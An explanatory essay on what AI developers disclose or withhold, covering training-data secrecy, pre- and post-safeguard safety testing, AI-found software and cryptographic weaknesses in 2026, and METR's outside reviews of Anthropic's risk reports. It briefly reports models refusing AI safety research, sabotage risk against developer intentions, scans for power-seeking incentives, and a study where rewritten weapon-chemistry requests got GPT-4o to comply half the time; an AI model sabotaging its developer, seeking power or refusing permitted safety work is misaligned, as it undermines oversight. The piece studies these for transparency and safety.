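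Architecture, size and training method are harder to classify. They are the main things a rival would copy, but a hostile state with a large budget could also use them to build a powerful model without safeguards. Bostrom's worry about a tighter race also applies here. A model's exact design matters less for judging risk than some facts about its training, such as how the developer taught it to refuse dangerous requests.

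All three kinds of secrecy apply to training data. A rival could copy a good selection of sources. Google also fears data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer will collect it. That risk is a good reason to hide a list of websites that a company plans to collect from again, but a weaker reason to hide a finished dataset's size or mix of languages. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits also discourage disclosure, and that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

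Outsiders need to know what a model was trained on partly so they can judge its test scores. OpenAI checked whether GPT-4 had seen its exam questions during training, ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It also discarded results from BIG-bench, a collection of tests, after finding parts of it in the training data. These precautions were sensible, but outsiders could not repeat the checks without access to the data. IBM gives outside parties such as auditors access to its data, so they can check it without IBM publishing it in full. California now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

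Some of the most useful risk data was not on OpenAI's list of omissions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work.

To illustrate this, the researchers gave four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 with less than 15%. The experiment was only a rough substitute for a full safety test, because the researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards. But it revealed a large difference in risk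 between two models with similar knowledge, without the researchers needing to know either model's size, training data or compute.

### Low scores and safety practice

A company with a low transparency score may still have good safety practices. The index gives a disclosure about water use the same weight as one about dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI lost most of its points on subjects with little direct bearing on catastrophic risk. Bowen and colleagues judged OpenAI's safety evaluations of o1 the most transparent of those they reviewed. The index also measures only what is public, so a developer that showed everything to a regulator and published nothing would score close to zero.

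Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into taking part. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because they could disclose information that wasn't publicly available. Less open companies may also be less willing to write a report. The share of companies that agreed to submit one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

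Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure is largely a matter of choice, because some companies disclose almost everything about a subject and others disclose nothing. Nobody forces a company to be silent, but silence benefits some companies more than others. IBM had less to lose by publishing a model's costs, because the model was small and IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. Publishing more therefore doesn't show that IBM is more honest than other companies.

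A company with a respectable score is not necessarily careful, either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, grades companies on safety itself. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company received better than a C+ in July 2026 and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments.

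Neither kind of grade can show whether a company had a good reason to withhold a particular fact. A trusted reviewer would have to judge that, and OpenAI's 2023 plan to consult third parties was a step toward having one. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. But she thought individual companies should not make such decisions alone, and she wanted independent bodies to do more to examine the risks.

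## Security flaws found by AI: Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026, AI models began finding serious software flaws by the thousand, and they also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The models' developers had to decide whom to tell, and when. An attacker who learns the details of an unfixed flaw can start using them the same day against everyone who runs the software, whereas one who learned how much computing went into GPT-4 would still have had to train a model.

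### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Security researchers settled on a routine for such discoveries long before AI models could make them. Coordinated disclosure usually runs like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and works out what an attacker could do with it.
2. The finder reports it privately to whoever maintains the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, whether or not the maintainer likes it.
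4. The maintainer writes and releases a fix, and users install it.
5. The finder publishes the details, sometimes a few weeks after the fix so that slower users can catch up.

The deadline exists because a company with an embarrassing flaw in its product may want to keep it secret to protect itself, and without a deadline it could keep citing security as the reason. Publication at the end of the process lets other researchers check the finder's claim and look for the same mistake elsewhere. The routine works well if somebody can write a fix within a few months and flaws arrive slowly enough for maintainers to deal with them.

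### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Discoveries of security flaws became much more frequent in April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company had shown at launch that the model could find flaws and turn them into working attacks without human help.

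Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* lists Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple and Cisco among the founding partners. The program later grew to about 200 organizations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Within weeks, the program had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic withheld details of the unpatched flaws.

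Secrecy about each flaw ends when the flaw is fixed. The restriction on the model had a less definite end point, because nobody can say exactly when defenders have had enough of a head start. The wait for general access to a model of the same class was short. Anthropic released one, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Defenders who were not among the 200 had to wait. *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that if only a few foreign models can find and fix flaws, foreigners effectively decide when a country can defend itself. It also reports that many Chinese firms have only restricted access to leading foreign models, and that security questions can trigger identity checks or account suspensions. The newspaper was making a case for Chinese models, but a small American software maker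 could have raised the same complaint about Glasswing.

Restricting a model can also help to sell it, because a company that calls its product too dangerous for the public is telling customers and investors how capable it is. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. The stakes were much higher in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. OpenAI could have pleased both investors and regulators that week when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first.

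In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence about Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic therefore had good grounds for caution, because exploitation does the damage. The practical gain in finding flaws, the ability that Glasswing's partners most needed, was unclear.

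The count of 10,000 flaws doesn't settle the question because there is no baseline to compare it with. Older models or ordinary tools might have found many of the same flaws if 200 organizations had searched with the same money and staff. A fair comparison would require running an older model on the same code and reporting the cost of each search, the number of flaws found and the share that maintainers confirmed. Those figures wouldn't lead an attacker to a flaw, so a developer that wants outsiders to believe its security reasons can publish the figures while keeping the flaws secret.

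### Proving later what a company knew earlier

Until the finder of a security flaw publishes the details, outsiders cannot verify that it found anything. A hash commitment partly solves this. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the document, or to find a second document that gives the same string.

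Suppose a company finds a flaw in April and writes a report on it. It publishes the report's hash immediately and the report itself in September, after the fix. Anyone can then hash the report and compare the result with the hash from April. If they match, the company had exactly that report in April.

A document's hash reveals nothing as long as nobody can guess the document. In late November 2026, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson said he had been briefed on an unpublished Anthropic paper and posted a hash of its title. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* dates the post to a Sunday and reports that someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning. A title is short and uses predictable words, so a computer can hash one guess after another until a result matches the posted hash.

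Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a salt, a string of random characters, to the title before hashing it. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer testing a trillion of them per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, even if its operator already knew the title.

A matching hash shows when a company made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong. A company could also publish the hashes of ten contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that came true, so outsiders should count the hashes and expect to see a document for each.

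### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In RSA, a widely used method, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Anyone who could do that could read other people's messages or forge digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software. A large enough quantum computer could solve this problem and the one behind elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore finalized three post-quantum standards, which rely on different problems.

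Coordinated disclosure works poorly for mathematical weaknesses. No maintainer can repair the mathematics, so every organization that uses the method has to replace it. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods. A finder who waited for everyone to replace a weak method could wait years, and notifying everyone who has to act would effectively make the weakness public.

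Between July and December 2026, AI companies faced this decision at least four times and chose differently:

| Finding | Did people rely on the affected method? | What the companies made public |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK (Anthropic, July) | No, it was a candidate standard | The attack |
| 1024-bit RSA (Google DeepMind, November) | Only in old systems | Two weaknesses in a method already out of favor |
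| Structured lattices (Anthropic, November) | Yes, but the attack was impractical | Four papers, after two weeks of private review |
| Unnamed cryptography (Anthropic and OpenAI, December) | Yes | That weaknesses exist, and which standards they do not affect |

The easiest decision concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. On July 28, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the work took the model about 60 hours. According to ITWeb, the attack cuts the effort needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, enough to shorten a 10,000-year computation to about 80 minutes. HAWK's designers withdrew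 the scheme on July 29.

Nobody's data depended on HAWK, so publishing the flaw endangered no one, and it may have prevented the adoption of a weak standard. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes. Standards bodies are still choosing among new schemes, and a weak one is far easier to drop now than after billions of devices use it.

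In early November, Google DeepMind announced findings on two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* reports that AI agents guided by human experts found both within weeks. One affects older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many 1024-bit keys in bulk. Experts had been telling people to abandon keys of this length for more than a decade, and a public announcement may persuade remaining users to switch when advice has not. It also shows attackers that old equipment is worth examining, and some of that equipment is hard to replace.

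### Two weeks of private review

Anthropic's next decision after HAWK concerned lattices, the regular grids of points on which two of the post-quantum standards are based. The main result was a method that could, in theory, let a quantum computer solve some of the underlying problems faster than before. It would help only with keys far larger than anyone uses, because existing attacks are still much faster at real key sizes.

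Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* reports that Anthropic shared the work with several outside cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publishing it. Rumors got out in the meantime. On November 26, *Nature* ran an explainer on whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend people were speculating that RSA with 2048-bit keys had been broken. After the papers came out, the mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that everyone who had kept the secret had caused unnecessary panic.

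Glazer has a point, since the result turned out to be harmless, but Anthropic could not be sure of that until experts on these standards had looked for ways to extend it. The delay also gave the public an independent opinion on the day of publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, formed by more than 20 cryptographers, announced that the attack fell far short of compromising the current standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) blames the alarm mostly on commentators who did not wait.

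The group's opinion covered only the papers it had seen. Many readers took it to mean that the rumors were baseless, but two days later the US government showed that they had some basis.

### The December statements

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the government had been talking in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power.

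The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* article of December 3, based on accounts from people familiar with the matter, that dates the request to some weeks earlier. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied.

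On December 2, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices did not say which cryptography. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the detailed guidance, which calls for operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for these systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. The guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade has to wait. It does not describe any method as broken or weakened.

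Eight technology companies endorsed the warning that evening. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called it "a big deal," but added that "we can't give you all the details yet," according to Arab News.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were the source. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

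The companies did not mention a request to pause. They said they test their models' cryptographic abilities so that defenders have time to act. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interpreted this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Outsiders have fairly good evidence that the weaknesses exist. Two rival companies reported them, and the NSA acted on the reports. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid" in a *Financial Times* interview quoted in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. None of these organizations would gain much by inventing a flaw that would alarm their own customers or citizens. Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted on the finding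 by moving up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The identity of the affected methods is an open secret at best. When asked which systems might be affected, Prince pointed to RSA and elliptic curves, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Anthropic and OpenAI did not confirm this. Mowshowitz notes that Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Defenders have to make visible changes like this to protect themselves, and anyone, including attackers, can draw inferences from them, which limits how long this kind of secrecy can last.

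Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public," which is the most important claim about them and the hardest to check. The three federal offices wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." That wording leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow, such as an attacker with an enormous budget going after a few valuable targets. The offices may not have meant it that way, but the difference is worth noting because VandeHei reported that the companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing.

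To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know:

- which methods the weaknesses affect, and at what key sizes
- how much computing an attack would take today
- how fast that figure is falling as models find improvements
- whether anyone else has found the same weaknesses, or stolen them

The agencies reached their assessment together with the technology companies involved, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, so the two reassurances are not independent. The British reassurance may also depend on what the Americans shared.

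Even if the claim is true, it covers less than it seems to. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this situation, first framed with quantum computers in mind. Let *x* be the number of years a secret has to stay secret, *y* the years an organization needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. The organization has a problem if

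*x* + *y* > *z*.

A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems is already too late to protect all of them if the encryption is broken in 15 years. "No immediate threat" means only that *z*, the time until the break, is greater than zero. The companies are rushing to finish by mid-2027, which suggests that they want *y*, the time needed to change systems, to be very small, but doesn't reveal their estimate of *z*.

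Of the withheld facts, the attack itself has the strongest case for secrecy because it is extremely dangerous. "Methods" may also cover how the companies got their models to find it, which rivals would want to know as much as spies would. The case for withholding the discovery dates is more doubtful. They might help a foreign government estimate which generation of models could make the same discovery, and therefore how soon its own might. But they would also show how long the companies waited before telling the government, and how long banks and hospitals went without a warning. The NSA presumably knows the dates, and it could confirm that each report arrived within, say, two weeks of the discovery without publishing either date.

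The NSA, too, has mixed motives for secrecy, because it reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. It would have had some reason to stay quiet about a weakness if it wanted to exploit it. But it published a warning, sooner than the companies expected according to VandeHei, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weakness for its own use.

### Careful disclosure and slower research

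Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, because defenders need time to assess and respond (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she objects to slowing the research itself. In her view, cryptography is strong because people have spent decades attacking it in the open, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She argues that a pause would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses while defenders learned nothing. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

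The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support her argument. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third group could too, and secrecy delays others less than it would if the discovery had taken a unique insight. The joint statement cites her argument, which also serves the interests of the two companies, since both would prefer not to stop.

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The labs are largely responsible for their own security, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that recent break-ins at AI companies make any such findings vulnerable. An adversary might be able to copy in one night a finding that would take it two years to make on its own. American labs also add to what a thief could take each time they improve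 an attack.

Goldwasser's argument does not resolve this fear, because a discovery that others will eventually make can still do harm if it reaches them early. But if all research stopped, neither the companies nor the NSA would know how fast the danger was growing or whether the replacement methods were sound. The reported fallback, a small team in close contact with the agency, looks more defensible than a complete halt because research would continue while fewer people and computers held the findings. However, the NSA, which already checks some unreleased models, would also gain influence over what the team published.

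### Evidence that gives nothing away

The companies could in principle prove some of their claims without revealing an attack, most simply by solving a public challenge. Cryptographers have long published large numbers for others to factor, or split into primes. The primes are very hard to find but easy to check, since anyone can multiply them together. A correct solution shows that someone factored the number but not how. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896, a challenge number 896 bits long, had been factored with Claude's help 16 days after RSA-260, another number in the series.

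A solved challenge does not by itself prove that there is a new weakness, because a big budget and known methods might be enough for a number not much larger than earlier records. A solution to the 2048-bit challenge would leave no doubt, but it would require an actual break, which the companies have not achieved. It would also be a bad way to inform the public, because attackers would learn that a break was possible at the same time as everyone else.

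In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green distinguishes attacks that can be checked by running them from attacks that are too slow to run, where experts have to check the reasoning. Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack, because it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme and anyone can see whether it recovers a key. The same Anthropic post described an attack of the second kind, which is faster than earlier attacks on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting stored data, but still too slow to run. A computer-checked proof helps only if it proves the right theorem, and human experts often have to judge that. The December findings, as VandeHei describes them, seem closer to the second kind.

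A zero-knowledge proof can handle claims that would take too long to demonstrate. Goldwasser helped invent the idea in the 1980s. A standard illustration uses a color-blind friend and two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. You want to convince your friend that the colors differ without revealing which ball is which. The friend holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, chooses whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same color, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince the friend, who still doesn't know which ball is red.

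Cryptographers know how to do the same, in principle, for any mathematical statement with a proof that a computer can check. A company that had proved that its attack needs fewer than a certain number of steps could convince everyone that it had the proof without revealing it. But the statement itself would have to be public, and a precise statement would reveal which method is weak and by how much. The company could make the statement less specific, for instance by proving only that at least one of five listed methods is weaker than experts believed. Many practical attacks have no complete proof, and researchers trust them because they work in experiments. In those cases, there may be nothing suitable to prove.

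These techniques can show that a danger exists, which few people doubt in this case, but no challenge or proof can show that it is remote. The claim of "no immediate threat" depends on how much computing power other countries have, how well the labs guard their files and whether someone will soon find a better attack. A trusted reviewer could at least examine the evidence on these points, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group examined the lattice papers before publication. Eurasia Review proposes that independent groups issue short, dated assessments of what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do.

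The review group has asked AI companies to report, besides their successes, what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort each attempt took. This would be valuable risk data, because a method that has survived a serious attack by the best models deserves more trust than one that nobody has tested. For most methods, the results would also be safe to publish. But while some weaknesses remain secret, readers could use a complete list of the systems that resisted to work out which ones did not. For now, the companies could show the full list only to reviewers and would have to omit some results from the public version.

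## An outside check on redactions: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since August 2025, Anthropic has let an outside reviewer, METR, read some of the evidence about its models that it withholds from the public. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how much risk its models pose, and redacts some passages before publication. METR reads the full text and publishes its opinion of the argument and of any redactions. This puts METR roughly in the position of a trusted reviewer who can vouch for a developer's decision to withhold information.

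### The pilot review

The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its subject was sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, will contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how the two organizations worked:

1. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft with the proposed redactions and replacement text. It also shared an internal review by its own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier safety tests.
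2. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or reject, with reasons.
3. METR asked for more detail on five subjects, and Anthropic answered in writing and in calls with staff.
4. Anthropic revised its report, and METR revised its review. An earlier version of the review listed 23 problems with the report, and the final one lists 12.
5. Anthropic read the review before publication to check that it leaked nothing confidential, and changed nothing.

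METR agreed that the risk was low. In the broadest item on its checklist, it asked Anthropic to confirm that it had held back nothing researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. Milgrom's full-disclosure result depends on buyers being able to verify a statement much like this one. METR tried to verify Anthropic's answers by asking the company to let its employees read them, so that anyone who knew they were wrong could object. It also sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one when it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not publish the answers.

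Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure can make the reasoning less trustworthy. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject with another model, Haiku 4.5. Someone who saw only the finished report could not have prompted that correction. METR had much more access than in earlier evaluations, and in this case that access improved the public record as well as METR's private understanding.

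### Four criteria

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four criteria, which METR used again in March 2026:

- **Scope:** the general nature and extent of the redactions.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons that Anthropic gives publicly.
- **Balancing test:** whether Anthropic has fairly weighed its own valid reasons for secrecy against the public's interest in openness.
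- **Materiality:** whether any redaction is material to METR's substantive disagreements with the report's claims.

Taken literally, the materiality criterion is too narrow because it covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement METR has. It would miss a redacted page that persuaded METR a model is safe, even though the public couldn't see that evidence. In practice, METR asked the broader question of whether the redacted content mattered to its assessment of the report's claims.

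Anthropic said the text it redacted from the pilot report would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the status of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that the rest of the text was intact.

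METR agreed that the redacted text fell under the two stated reasons and that the balance was reasonable. But it did not break the redactions down by reason, so readers can't tell how much of the missing text would have helped an attacker. The only harm METR spelled out was that the details would plausibly benefit Anthropic's competitors.

### The compute estimate

METR judged two redactions material. Both concerned how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models. One compared Opus 4 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and relied on an estimate of effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computing that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of methods. It rises when a company uses more computing and also when it finds better methods:

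effective compute = actual compute × gain from better methods.

As a hypothetical example, a model trained with twice as much compute as its predecessor, using methods three times as efficient, has six times the effective compute.

The estimate matters for risk because tests can miss abilities. A model's performance usually improves fairly predictably with effective compute, so if the increase was modest, a huge jump in ability that every test missed would be surprising. METR considered this information especially important for its view of what Opus 4 could do. The other material redaction covered the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR used that information to decide whether the report's conclusion also applied to the newer model.

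The estimate also has commercial value, though an attacker would have little use for it. In the example, a rival that learned the sixfold figure and guessed from Anthropic's chip supply that actual compute had doubled could work out that Anthropic's methods had become three times as efficient. The rival would then know how valuable Anthropic's research was, but not how to copy it.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarize the redacted information. In response, Anthropic stated in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that the estimate and details themselves should stay secret.

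This was a modest gain for the public. Readers learned that the evidence existed and that METR had seen it, but not whether the increase was twofold or twentyfold. A ceiling, such as "less than tenfold," would have told them much more while revealing less to rivals than the exact figure would. METR's reasoning is also a little hard to follow. It wrote that disclosing each redacted item would have a "marginal or negative" benefit for transparency or safety, though it had just called some of the same information especially important. It may have thought its own assurance was an adequate substitute for disclosure. But METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute, so the public was relying on METR's opinion of figures that METR had largely taken on trust.

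### Checking the labels

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, contained five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR could therefore check the reasons more closely in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026.

Four of the footnotes cited "intellectual property protection." METR thought these labels broadly appropriate but found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. A training method can be intellectual property, whereas a disappointing sales forecast, for example, is just information a company would rather keep from its rivals and customers. Because "commercially sensitive" is a looser label, a company could more easily use it to withhold embarrassing facts. METR did not suggest that this passage contained any.

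The fifth footnote gave "public safety reasons" for the redaction, but METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons." Operational security usually means protecting an organization's own systems and routines, so readers would have learned from the longer label that the redaction also protected Anthropic. Both reasons concern attackers, so the passage would count as security confidentiality under either label.

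METR concluded that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of them with little downside. METR wrote this in its review of the February 11 draft and repeated it about the revised March 3 draft, so Anthropic had apparently not acted on the suggestion in between, and METR has no power to make it do so.

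Anthropic also had rights over the review itself. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. Anthropic had argued that the two models were similar enough for Opus 4.5's record to be reassuring about Opus 4.6. METR had seen private details of the changes and thought the changes were plausibly too large for that record to provide strong assurance. The material redactions of 2025 covered the same kind of information, but this time the information made METR less confident in Anthropic's argument. Readers could learn from the review that the withheld evidence weakened Anthropic's case on this point, though not what the details were.

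### Objections settled in private

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. In its review of the February draft, it marked three objections as resolved by private correspondence and downgraded a fourth from significant to minor.

METR disclosed more about some of these exchanges than others. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained privately, and METR withdrew its objection without passing on the explanation, so the public has to trust METR's judgment of it. The objection that METR downgraded concerned an automated scan of training exercises for incentives to seek power. METR told readers that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises and that Anthropic had done a basic human review of those, which lets readers judge Anthropic's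 answer for themselves.

Some of Anthropic's private answers to METR later became public. In one case, Anthropic had left out a test result because it thought the test had not drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic told METR that the score was low, METR published this, and Anthropic added information on the subject to its revised report.

METR published its reviews of both drafts and recommended that readers use the first review, because it covered the report as METR originally received it. The second lists the objections METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions, including two significant ones. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic's original argument would have looked stronger than it was.

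### Evidence that never appears in a report

When a report is redacted, readers can see that something is missing and roughly where it belongs, and a footnote may explain why. If the company never wrote a fact into the report, readers have no sign that it is missing. A reviewer can check every redaction by comparing the redacted and unredacted versions, but to check for omissions it needs to know what else the company knows.

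METR said in March that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the information it shared in private correspondence. Anthropic had told METR, for example, that one set of experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's score. This made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

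The next review showed that a report can be misleading even without redactions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that section. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

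Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and described its follow-up conversations. METR found that the lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely," defined as less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. It would have been more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

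METR called the miscount a significant issue. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it prepared an updated review that left the issue out. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low only because of outside evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

The wording of a survey question would be of little use to an attacker or a rival. Anthropic may have left it out for brevity, but the omission made the evidence look stronger than it was. A reader who judged openness by counting redactions would have missed this. METR again did not review whether Anthropic should have included its non-public evidence, which also covered internal tests and monitoring of how fast its models were improving.

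Reviewing redactions but not omissions also creates a bad incentive, because a company can get a more favorable verdict by leaving information out. There is no sign that Anthropic did this deliberately. It gave METR the material that exposed the problems with its survey, which a company trying to game the review probably wouldn't have done.

### More access and heavier redaction

METR published three more documents on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR's access and Anthropic's control over what METR publishes have not moved together:

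| METR's publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | What Anthropic had METR remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | To read it before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | Details in one minor point |
| May 2026, automated research | Private supplement, survey questions, earlier answers | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
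| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026, speed of AI research | About 11 weeks of internal data, staff interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, more access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model could read internal Slack channels, documents and code to write a review for the same report. Anthropic was evidently able to give a reviewer that much access, although a developer's own model is hardly independent.

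By then Anthropic had begun to offer people something similar. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic said it was giving this access because it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information."

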